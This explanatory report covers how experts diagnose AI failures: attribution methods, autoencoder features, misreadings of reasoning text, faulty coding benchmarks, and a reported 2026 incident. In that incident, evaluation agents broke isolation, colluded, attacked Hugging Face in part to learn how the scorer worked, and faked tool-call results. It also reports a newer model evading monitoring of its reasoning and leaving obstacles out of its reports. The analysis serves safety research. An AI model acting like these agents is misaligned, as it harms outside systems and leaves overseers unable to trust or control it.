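Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form expectations about a model's performance. They collected 19,000 examples, drawn from 79 tasks, of people seeing whether a model answered one question correctly and judging how it would do on another. People generalised in consistent ways that software could predict, but the models' abilities didn't follow the same pattern. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them.

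This consistency makes agreement between auditors less reassuring. If most people draw the same conclusions from a model's successes, two auditors facing an unfamiliar system may independently form the same wrong picture of its weaknesses. The study would be worth repeating with current systems, because its models are now old and people may have learned since 2024 to expect errors that are less humanlike.

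### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested the same human auditors on known faults across several architectures. Nobody therefore knows how much accuracy auditors lose when the architecture changes, or whether those with adaptive expertise lose less.

A language model has come closer to passing such a test than any person. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026), it looked for a planted flaw in each of 24 medical prediction models. It could only submit queries and read the predictions, so it didn't need to understand how each model worked inside. It audited every model three times and found the flaw in 69 of the 72 attempts. All three misses were on the same model, so repeated audits agreed even when they were wrong. A simple script found all 24 flaws, which suggests that they weren't especially hard to detect. Even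 so, auditing by query alone is probably the kind of diagnostic skill most likely to carry over to new architectures.

To test properly whether human auditors' skill carries over, researchers would plant the same fault, such as misreading dates, in an ordinary transformer, a state-space model, and a diffusion model, and perhaps in single-agent and multi-agent versions of each. The same auditors would examine faulty and sound versions of every system in random order, without learning the answers until the end. Researchers would have to check that the fault showed up equally often in each system. Otherwise, they could conclude that an architecture was harder to diagnose when the fault was just rarer in it.

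The auditing time required may be one reason nobody has done this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correct diagnoses from 50% to 30%, a study would need about 93 independent diagnoses for each architecture. Using the same auditors for each architecture could reduce that number somewhat. Shenoy and colleagues' study of sabotaged research, one of the largest of its kind, included 104 audits in total. At 90 minutes per audit, comparing two architectures would take about 280 hours of auditors' time.

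## Whether seeing inside a model brings experts closer to agreement

Examining a model's internals might help two auditors resolve a disagreement about a trace. But internals are hard to read, and the extra evidence could instead give each auditor more support for the explanation they already favoured. The record so far is mixed. The auditors in the sandbagging game had probe readings that correctly pointed to Cedar but gave them little weight, and AuditBench's automated investigator did best with a tool that used only text.

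### What an attribution method shows

An attribution method scores each piece of a model's input by how much it contributed to what the model wrote. Suppose the refund agent writes that the parcel arrived in "March", and an auditor wants to know why it didn't write "April". Before choosing a word, a language model gives every candidate a raw score, called a logit. A contrastive method starts from the gap between the wrong word and the right one,

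$$\Delta\ell = \ell(\text{March}) - \ell(\text{April}),$$

and works backwards through the network, dividing the gap among the earlier words. Words that pushed the model towards "March" get positive scores, and words that pushed it towards "April" get negative ones. The auditor sees a heatmap of the text, with the positive words in red and the negative ones in blue.

If "03/04/2026" were bright red on the heatmap, the auditor would know that the database's reply had mattered. If an example date in the shop's instructions were red too, the heatmap would fit two explanations. One auditor might conclude that the model had copied the example's format, while another might say that it always reads dates the American way and that the example made little difference.

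In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried this method on failures from standard tests of instruction following, maths, coding and agents. In one case, a small model was told to write a Shakespearean itinerary for Japan without commas, but it put one after "golden halls". The researchers compared the comma with "and". The word "commas" in the instructions clearly pushed a larger version of the model away from using one, but it didn't do this in the small model. They call this underweighting relevant words, and it was the most common pattern in all four tests.

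Two annotators, apparently from the research team, independently labelled the results. They first recorded whether the heatmap explained the failure, only a more detailed map of influence between layers did, or neither did. They then labelled each explained failure as too little weight on relevant words, too much on irrelevant ones, or both. After the first batch, they discussed the definitions and labelled again.

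| Label | Type of test | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Instruction following | 71.4% of 21 | |
| Outcome | Maths | 50.0% of 16 | |
| Outcome | Coding | 47.4% of 19 | 88.2% of 34 |
| Pattern | Instruction following | 38.9% of 18 | |
| Pattern | Maths | 40.0% of 5 | |
| Pattern | Coding | 58.3% of 12 | 83.3% of 24 |

Only the coding rows allow a fair comparison, because the other tests have no published results from after the discussion. The annotators probably hadn't seen the second batch of coding failures before, since the two batches, of 19 and 34, add up to the roughly 53 usable failures the test supplied. The samples are small, so the 95% intervals are wide. For agreement on outcomes, the interval runs from 27% to 68% before the discussion and from 73% to 95% after it, so that improvement is fairly clear. For agreement on patterns,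 the intervals are 32% to 81% and 64% to 93%, which overlap a lot, so the improvement is less clear.

None of these figures is corrected for chance agreement. If both annotators put 80% of failures in one outcome category and split the rest equally between the other two, they would agree 66% of the time by chance. Agreement of 88.2% would then correspond to a kappa of about 0.65.

The low figures before the discussion are more informative about the value of internals. The annotators saw the same heatmaps, but on the coding failures they agreed less than half the time about whether the maps explained anything. Agreement rose after they settled what the categories meant, as it did for MAST's annotators. The study had no comparison group that diagnosed the same failures from the text alone, so it can't show whether the heatmaps helped people agree.

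The annotators also worked on failures that suited the method. Tan and colleagues kept between 17% and 41% of the failures from each test. They dropped the others mostly because they couldn't find one alternative word that would have corrected the model. Many of the remaining maths failures were still unexplained. In one, the model had worked out that 1.0175²⁰ was about 1.4 and then wrote "0" as the next digit instead of "1". Knowing which earlier words mattered couldn't explain this error, because it doesn't show how a model calculates a power.

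The evidence also depends on what the auditor thinks the model should have written. For 12 failures, the researchers tried three other words the model might reasonably have written instead of its mistake. On average, about 7.5 of the ten most influential words stayed the same. The heatmaps are therefore reasonably stable, but two auditors with different corrections in mind would see somewhat different ones.

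### When the tools contradict each other

Auditors who use different attribution methods may disagree because those methods can give conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues interviewed data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) and found that 84% had encountered such conflicts in their daily work. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) notes that people facing these conflicts have little evidence about which explanation to trust, if any.

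The comma example shows how much the choice of method can matter. A simple method based on gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each input, gave the highest scores to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean". Tan and colleagues' preferred method and a closely related one highlighted "not allowed" and "commas". An auditor who saw only the gradient scores might have blamed the request for Shakespearean style.

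Experiments can help choose between tools. On 60 failures, Tan and colleagues hid the highest-scoring pieces of text one after another until the model no longer preferred its mistake. This took an average of 1.7 pieces with the method they favored, 2.0 with the related method and 3.7 with the gradient method. This is good evidence that the better methods find text the mistake depends on, but it doesn't test the auditor's explanation. Hiding "03/04/2026" would probably stop the refund agent from writing "March" no matter what caused the misreading.

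*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it more often. Auditors using different methods on such a model would probably give more similar diagnoses. But because the training rewards agreement, the methods could also agree on a wrong explanation.

### What a sparse autoencoder shows

A heatmap shows which words influenced a model, whereas a sparse autoencoder is meant to show what the model was representing at the time. It gives the auditor a list of active features and, for each one, other passages that activate it. In the refund run, the auditor might find that the delivery date activated a feature that otherwise responds to dates in American documents. That would support the idea that the model read the date with the month first.

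But the auditor would have to trust the feature's description. There are usually too many features for people to describe, so language models write the descriptions and often grade them. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three experts check this automated process on 16,384 features from Gemma 2 9B, an openly available language model. The experts had one to three years of experience in interpretability, and each worked alone for about two hours.

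The experts first looked for pairs of features that divided one concept arbitrarily. In one pair, a feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which had its own feature. They then judged whether the remaining features' descriptions matched the text that activated them. When a description did not match, they decided whether it had missed a surface pattern such as spelling or a shared context, or whether no description could have been accurate because the feature followed no coherent pattern.

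Each expert gave a final label to between 85 and 106 features by hand, and software extended those labels to all the others. These are the resulting totals:

| Expert | Arbitrary split | Well described | Missed surface pattern | Missed context | No coherent pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 8,403 | 70 | 731 | 7,123 |
| 2 | 18 | 7,567 | 1,187 | 243 | 7,369 |
| 3 | 42 | 7,319 | 820 | 590 | 7,613 |

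All three experts independently identified the same main failure, features with no coherent pattern. This is useful to an engineer because it suggests retraining the autoencoder rather than asking for better descriptions. The experts agreed much less on the rarer failures. One counted 17 times as many missed surface patterns as another.

The totals are less solid than they look, because the experts identified only 16, 20 and 25 incoherent features by hand and the software identified the rest. The first expert labelled more arbitrary splits (26) than incoherent features (16) by hand, but the hand counts aren't representative either, because everyone looked for splits first, as the procedure required.

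To compare the experts with automation, one of the researchers read a language model's reasons for its own labels, then relabelled the 233 features that at least one expert had labelled by hand. Measured against these new labels, simple rules based on the automated scores caught only 10% of the incoherent features and passed 58% of them as well described. The experts' sessions, including the software's labels, caught 67% to 87% of the incoherent features, so people did recover failures that the automation had passed. They also raised more false alarms, recognising only 55% to 75% of the well-described features, compared with 84% for the rules.

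Kim and colleagues summarise performance with macro-F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms, weights every category equally, and has a maximum of 1. The rules scored 0.36, and the three experts' sessions scored barely higher, at 0.37 to 0.41. The labels the experts had assigned by hand scored much higher, at 0.60 to 0.65. But the reference set is one researcher's opinion, so even these scores measure agreement with another expert more than accuracy.

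Combining all three experts' sessions raised the score to 0.62, but this isn't good evidence for pooling their judgement. At least one expert had labelled each feature in the reference set by hand, so combining the sessions replaced all the software's labels with human ones. That replacement produced a net gain of 158 correct labels, while majority voting added nine. Only 33 of the features had hand labels from more than one expert. Cohen's kappa between pairs of experts, apparently calculated on those 33 features, was between 0.48 and 0.66.

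The order in which the experts looked at the evidence also mattered. One expert read the language models' descriptions before the examples, and for three features rejected the descriptions but later reversed the decision. For one of these features, the descriptions mentioned "missing", so the expert searched for that idea and found few matches, but later noticed phrases such as "citation omitted". The two experts who studied the examples first had no such reversals.

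These experts were diagnosing faults in an interpretability tool, not in a model's behaviour. An auditor of the refund agent would have to deal with the same faults and then work out whether the features were related to the refusal.

### Several mechanisms for one behaviour

Even perfect access to a model's internals may not single out one explanation. Suppose a hallway light has two switches and is on when exactly one of them is up. One electrician thinks the circuit checks that at least one switch is up and that they aren't both up. Another thinks it checks whether the first is up and the second down, or the reverse. Both correctly predict the light in all four positions, so flipping the switches can't show which electrician is right about the circuit.

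Opening the wall would show how a real light is wired to its switches, but looking inside a neural network may not settle what it computes. Suppose a neuron's activity is 0 when both switches are down, 0.5 when one is up and 1 when both are up. An analyst who counts anything above 0.25 as "on" would conclude that the neuron detects whether at least one switch is up, while an analyst who sets the threshold at 0.75 would conclude that it detects whether both are up. Each may be able to build a consistent account of the rest of the network from that interpretation.

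Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the possible explanations of a network trained to compute the logical function XOR. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 circuits that could each compute XOR alone, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate procedures and searching for neurons that carried out their steps. They found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each procedure. A match counted as perfect only if changing the neurons' activity changed the output exactly as the procedure predicted. Experiments on internals can therefore support incompatible explanations. The accounts of the XOR network contradict each other, unlike the two diagnoses of the refund run, which could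 both be true because either agent could have prevented the refusal.

The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute up to four functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. These networks are tiny compared with a language model, and Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not apply to larger models, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at that scale should show why.

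Experts can also choose different kinds of description. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that circuits aren't the only way to describe a mechanism. In the 1990s, researchers described recurrent networks as machines that move between a fixed set of states as they read a sentence.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the diagnosis. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic position that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the model. If two accounts of the refund agent both imply that writing "3 April 2026" will fix it, the shop doesn't need to choose between them. If only one implies that the fix will also work for orders with two delivery dates, the shop can test such an order. An auditor who has to say whether a model deceived its developer has a harder task, because accounts that predict the same behaviour might differ on whether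 it did.

### How people read a model's reasoning

Reasoning text seems to avoid these difficulties because anyone can read it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences in the text led to which. They had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 solve simple maths problems, then removed earlier sentences one at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the later sentence changed in meaning, it had depended on the one removed.

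They recruited 80 people with university degrees and gave each the same 50 questions. Each question showed the reasoning up to a target sentence and marked four earlier sentences, only one of which would change the target if removed. Participants also saw how the changed target sentence would begin.

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", although the obvious choice is the earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres. The model didn't need the restatement, presumably because it could still read the figure in the original question.

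Participants were right 29% of the time, where guessing would give 25%, and nobody scored above 48%. People who knew about reasoning text did no better than others, and spending longer on a question didn't help. Accuracy varied by model: it was 38% for DeepSeek-R1 and 21% for Qwen-3. The Qwen-3 result is below chance, which suggests that readers were making the same mistakes rather than just guessing.

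Pooling the participants' answers helped a little, with the most popular answer correct on 40% of the questions. But even on the 25 questions where at least half of the 80 participants chose the same answer, that answer was correct only 40% of the time (the abstract gives 42%). Random guessing would score at least 40% on 25 questions about 7% of the time.

The participants weren't auditors and had no training or feedback. Their task was also narrower than a diagnosis. The models had solved every problem correctly, so there was no failure to explain, and changing one sentence didn't necessarily affect the final answer. Tracing a wrong date may be easier, because the auditor has a specific fact to follow.

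Auditors would be prone to much the same mistake, though. If the refund agent repeats "03/04/2026" in its reasoning text and then writes "delivered 4 March", an auditor will probably assume that it based the second statement on the first. The agent may instead have gone back to the database's reply. An auditor who can rerun the model from that point could test this by removing the repeated date and letting the agent continue.

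Reasoning text can still be useful when it states a plan or a mistake outright. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, helped investigate how OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) reports that Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, said the investigation would have been much harder without transcripts of the agents' reasoning.

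### Reasoning text that reveals less

The reasoning text of newer models may give auditors less evidence of misbehavior. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of the model's reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the definition of monitorability from OpenAI's report, which is how much incriminating information the reasoning text contains when the model misbehaves.

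OpenAI also tested how often models could alter their reasoning text when told to. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reported that Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time in passages of 750 to 1,250 tokens (pieces of words). GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 16.1% of the time, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking only 1.7%. In March, OpenAI called GPT-5.4 Thinking's 0.3% rate a good sign, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. That test used longer passages, which are harder for models to control, so the increase since then is probably smaller than it looks.

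When researchers told Astra that they were monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote less. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no reasoning text. Auditors of those runs would be in much the same position as auditors of models that reason without text.

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* is partly reassuring. It reports that evidence the model could evade monitors came largely from tests that instructed it to try, that OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and that Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes several safety experts who were more worried about the precedent. Astra reportedly uses a "looped" design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, and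 they feared this would encourage other companies to go further until nobody could read a model's reasoning.

According to OpenAI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. The newer model was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, so auditors should compare its reports with the tool calls and results in the trace.

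None of these tests measured how often human auditors agreed or were right. But shorter reasoning will probably leave more room for rival explanations, because auditors can't settle a dispute by citing a step the model didn't write down.

OpenAI researchers have since studied why reasoning text became less revealing between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. Inc. Russia reported in November that they attribute the change to design choices, training methods and efforts to save computing power, as well as greater ability. Earlier OpenAI research found that a smaller model with long reasoning can sometimes match a stronger model with short reasoning and is easier to monitor, but needs more computing power. A company handling millions of requests could therefore pay a lot for reasoning that auditors can follow.

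## Real failures on which experts disagreed or changed their diagnosis

When an AI system fails in the real world, experts have to argue about the cause from whatever evidence they can get, because nobody planted the fault. Sometimes new evidence overturns a diagnosis that people have accepted for years. This has happened repeatedly with coding benchmarks, where people blamed models for failing tests that a correct answer could also fail.

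### Coding tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench, a 2023 benchmark, consists of real bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a bug report and the code from before the repair, and has to fix the bug. Hidden tests that the project's programmers wrote for their own repair then check the result. When a test fails, the natural diagnosis is that the model couldn't fix the bug.

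OpenAI's rival diagnosis in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) is that some tests reject correct repairs. One problem came from a bug report that a function ignored one of its settings. To pass, a model had to add a warning worded exactly like the original programmers' warning, although the report didn't mention any warning.

OpenAI had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 problems. Each developer first had to pass a test based on 50 problems that OpenAI's engineers had labelled. Three developers then rated how fair each problem's description and tests were, and OpenAI removed any problem that drew a serious complaint from even one of them. This eliminated 68.3% of the problems, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified.

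The results suggested many of the complaints were justified. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among problems of similar difficulty, as we would expect if the developers had removed unfair problems rather than hard ones.

No reviewer had made a serious complaint about any of the 500 remaining problems. But in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI reported serious flaws in 82 (59.4%) of the 138 problems that its o3 model didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers had reviewed each of the 138, and another team had checked every flaw they reported.

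In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. One test tries to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that weren't in the description. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests cover three, and models often fixed the one described and failed the tests for the others.

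These diagnoses don't depend on any theory about how the model works. Anyone can compare the test with the description and see that the name is missing.

Successes can be misdiagnosed too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a setting that the description didn't call for, but the model's reasoning text included the fact that a later version of the software had added it. The model had apparently learned this in training. OpenAI concluded that high scores increasingly measured how much of the benchmark a model had been trained on.

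### Whether the reviewers agreed

OpenAI gives no agreement statistic for the six engineers. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), a later study of automated quality checks, reports a kappa of 0.928 between two of its authors, who reviewed existing quality labels for SWE-bench Verified and a similar benchmark. But the researchers had first discarded every problem on which the original annotators disagreed, so the figure covers only the easy cases.

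Outside experts had estimated that far fewer problems were faulty. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) put the share at 5–10% of the benchmark. They examined 40 of the problems that none of five leading systems had solved and judged 14 (35%) invalid. The 82 problems OpenAI judged faulty make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so its figure is higher than theirs even if the 362 problems it didn't audit are all sound.

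Brand and Denain deliberately applied a strict standard to estimate an upper limit. For example, they rejected one problem because its description mentioned negative hours while its tests also checked negative minutes. They thought a looser standard would bring the total closer to 5%. OpenAI may have found more faults because more people reviewed each problem, but the two groups may also have used different standards for what counts as a fault. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still cites the 5–10% estimate.

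METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026) seems to contradict OpenAI even more directly. METR recruited four maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the benchmark's projects to review 31 AI-written repairs that had failed the tests. The repairs covered 27 problems, and the maintainers found a valid repair for only one problem. With so few problems, the true rate could be anywhere from nearly zero to about 19%.

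The two findings are compatible, because OpenAI asked whether a test could reject a correct repair and METR asked whether it actually had. Even when a problem has an unfair test, a model may fail because its repair doesn't work. So 59.4% is the share of audited problems with a serious flaw, not the share of failures that those flaws caused. Correcting the tests and regrading the models' old answers would show how many failures each flaw had caused.

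METR's maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already accepted. They did not know who had written the repairs, and they accepted only 68%, so they may also have rejected some AI-written repairs that worked. Some of the disagreement may have arisen because METR had removed the automatic checks that maintainers normally rely on, or because a project's standards can change over time, but it is still a lot of disagreement between people with authority over the same code.

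The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written repairs that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' strictness. Some of these repairs had poor style, but others didn't fix the bug or broke other code.

### The replacement benchmark

In February OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. The next day, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 of its problems, done with help from Claude. The audit found many tests that were too lenient and some that were plainly wrong. One of the wrong tests checked an operator that should return "true" when a value isn't on a list. The number 3 wasn't on the list, but the test required "false". The project later fixed the test, but the benchmark had copied the old version.

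In July, OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. In the first, AI agents inspected the code, ran tests and studied failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. In the second, five trained software engineers judged each task from its description, tests and reference solution before seeing the automated analysis. They referred disagreements and doubtful cases for further review.

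| Review | Problems examined | How the auditors chose them | Judged faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, 2024 | 1,699 | At random | 68.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified, Brand and Denain | 40 | Five leading systems all failed | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI | 138 | o3 often failed | 59.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, agents and a researcher | 286 | Automated filter | 70% |
| SWE-bench Pro, engineers | 286 | Automated filter | 87% |

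Most of the percentages can't be compared, because the auditors chose their problems so differently, but those in the last two rows can. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the whole benchmark, and the engineers judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between them.

The published totals also show that the two reviews could have reached the same verdict on at most 237 of the 286 tasks (83%), so Cohen's kappa was at most about 0.51. Reaching that maximum would require all 200 tasks from the first review to be among the engineers' 249. These figures measure agreement between the two review procedures, since OpenAI doesn't report how often individual engineers agreed.

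The engineers and the agents also differed on what was wrong. Their categories overlapped in 74% of cases, and the engineers more often chose several categories for one task. The engineers named lenient tests as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. The engineers' figure fits the LessWrong audit better.

OpenAI thinks the agents were too cautious about calling a task broken, but some of the engineers' complaints may have been unfair. The agents searched the surrounding code for clues to what a vague description meant, as a good programmer would. How much a model should be able to work out from such clues is still a matter of opinion. A commenter on the LessWrong post, who had audited the entire benchmark, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. OpenAI's total could be too low, because its engineers reviewed none of the 445 tasks that the filter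 passed.

### The Illusion of Thinking

A similar dispute concerned whether models can reason. In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested models that write out their reasoning, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, on puzzles of increasing size. Beyond a certain size, the models stopped solving the puzzles. As the puzzles got harder still, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. The researchers took this as a sign that the models' reasoning was fundamentally limited.

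The same month, *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) blamed the tests. One of the puzzles, River Crossing, requires pairs of people to cross a river in a small boat without breaking rules about who can be together. If the boat holds $k$ people and $k$ is three or less, the puzzle has a solution only when the number of pairs $N$ satisfies

$$N \le 2k - 1.$$

A three-person boat can therefore take at most five pairs across. Apple's researchers had used this boat to test six or more pairs and counted every answer to these impossible puzzles as a failure.

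The comment also criticised the grading of Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs. The shortest solution for $n$ discs takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so ten discs need 1,023 moves and 15 need 32,767. If a model gets each token right with probability $p$ and one wrong token counts as failure, its chance of a perfect answer $T$ tokens long is $p^T$. For 10,000 tokens, that is less than 37% when $p$ is 0.9999 and less than 0.005% when $p$ is 0.999. The comment cautions that this calculation doesn't prove a fundamental limit, because the calculation assumes that models can't recognise their limitations and adapt.

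This could also explain why the models wrote less on the hardest puzzles. A model that predicts the full list of moves will be too long might stop early, while still far below the limit. The drop in reasoning is therefore compatible with both diagnoses.

The River Crossing dispute was easier to settle, because the formula shows that the larger puzzles have no solution. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a replication from July 2025, accepted this criticism and tested only solvable puzzles on the models, which solved versions with more than 100 pairs. This is good evidence that the apparent collapse on River Crossing came from the test's unsolvable puzzles, although Apple's paper also includes an example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet making mistakes on a solvable puzzle with just two pairs.

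The replication gave the critics less support on Tower of Hanoi. Models worked through the puzzle a few moves at a time, so they no longer had to produce one very long answer, but they still had trouble at around eight discs. Output limits therefore weren't the whole explanation. It is still unclear whether the remaining failures show a limit on reasoning or an accumulation of small errors, and the models tested are now too old for us to learn much about current ones from the answer.

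### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking ExploitGym, a test of cybersecurity skills. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other and from the internet. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

The early diagnosis was that the agents wanted to cheat. Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that they had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass. OpenAI said the agents had acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write its technical account, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was fairly cautiously finding out what it could do.

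On 26 August a different diagnosis appeared. METR and Redwood Research published one joint report, so their conclusions count as a single opinion. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. (Greenblatt, of Redwood, was under contract to METR for the work, according to Wijk and colleagues.)

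Their best evidence is that the agents hardly needed the answers. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents found a general way to produce the codes they had to submit. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any code they hadn't obtained in the permitted way. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, but the belief explains why information about the scorer seemed more valuable to them than another copy of the answers.

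The investigators also had GPT-5.6 Sol label the motives in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several motives:

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
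| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model labelled about 60 agents as mainly trying to understand the scorer and about 30 as mainly looking for solutions or records of other attempts. If 15 of the first group belonged in the second, the two motives would be tied. The investigators say they didn't have time to check the labels carefully and that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, because past attempts could also contain clues about the scorer.

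There are other reasons to be cautious. About 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the investigators found that as an analyst it often accepted an agent's point of view uncritically. The labels also depend on reasoning text, which readers can easily misinterpret. The record of what the agents did was imperfect too, because in about 7% of the transcripts agents had falsified the results of some tool calls. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

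### What the two reports can and can't confirm

OpenAI published its own report the same day. The investigators had not seen it in advance and did not check its claims.

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 37 pages | 91 pages |
| Access | Its own systems, staff and records, with outside advisers including CrowdStrike | Six days at OpenAI, about 1,300 transcripts, 1.2 million message-board entries and conversations with nine researchers |
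| Period | Traces the behaviour back to May | Mainly 7–13 July |
| Main questions | How the failure arose and how to prevent another | What the agents did, how they cooperated and why |

The page counts come from Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The information about OpenAI's advisers comes from OpenAI (2026), the company's first public account of the incident.

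In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the agents' actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The news site CyberScoop reported in *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* that OpenAI had concluded the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. Accordingly, in its technical report, OpenAI plans to change how it trains models as well as how it secures and monitors them.

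This is a diagnosis of why the agents were prepared to break the rules and why nothing stopped them. It doesn't confirm or contradict METR and Redwood's view that curiosity about the scorer mattered more than stealing answers, and OpenAI's phrase from July is broad enough to cover both motives. The joint investigation's scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training. Because the reports address different questions, comparing them can't measure agreement. They also weren't fully independent, because OpenAI drew on the joint investigation for its report and the investigators had interviewed OpenAI's researchers.

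At OpenAI's request, the investigators also considered whether the test itself had contributed, and they thought it had. By one estimate, 30–40% of ExploitGym's tasks are impossible to complete in the permitted way. Agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat, which led many of them to the message board. The attack may therefore have several correct diagnoses, since it might have been prevented by better isolation, by agents willing to report that a task was impossible, or by a test without impossible tasks.

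To test the diagnosis of motive, OpenAI could tell one group of agents exactly how the scorer works, leave another group to guess, and check in a sealed simulation whether both groups still try to break in. But the investigators couldn't run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The terms also let OpenAI remove non-public information from the joint report, although the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* called the terms too restrictive and wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the agency that investigates American air accidents.

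### Which disputes the evidence settled

Experts settled disputes most convincingly when they could check the task without interpreting the model. Anyone can verify that a function name is missing, that a test contradicts the software's purpose, or that a river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six pairs. Rerunning Tower of Hanoi in smaller steps showed that output limits weren't the only cause of failure, but didn't identify what else caused it.

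Disputes about how many coding problems are faulty have lasted longer because they depend on what counts as fair. More reviewers would help find overlooked flaws, but adding them wouldn't settle how much a model should infer from a vague description. The agents' motives are even harder to establish, because the diagnosis depends on reading traces, and the investigators had to use a machine for most of the reading.

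Impossible or unfair tasks played a part in all of these cases, and the people who first interpreted the results usually assumed the tasks were sound. Auditors could avoid some of these mistakes by checking that a task can be done correctly before asking why the model failed.
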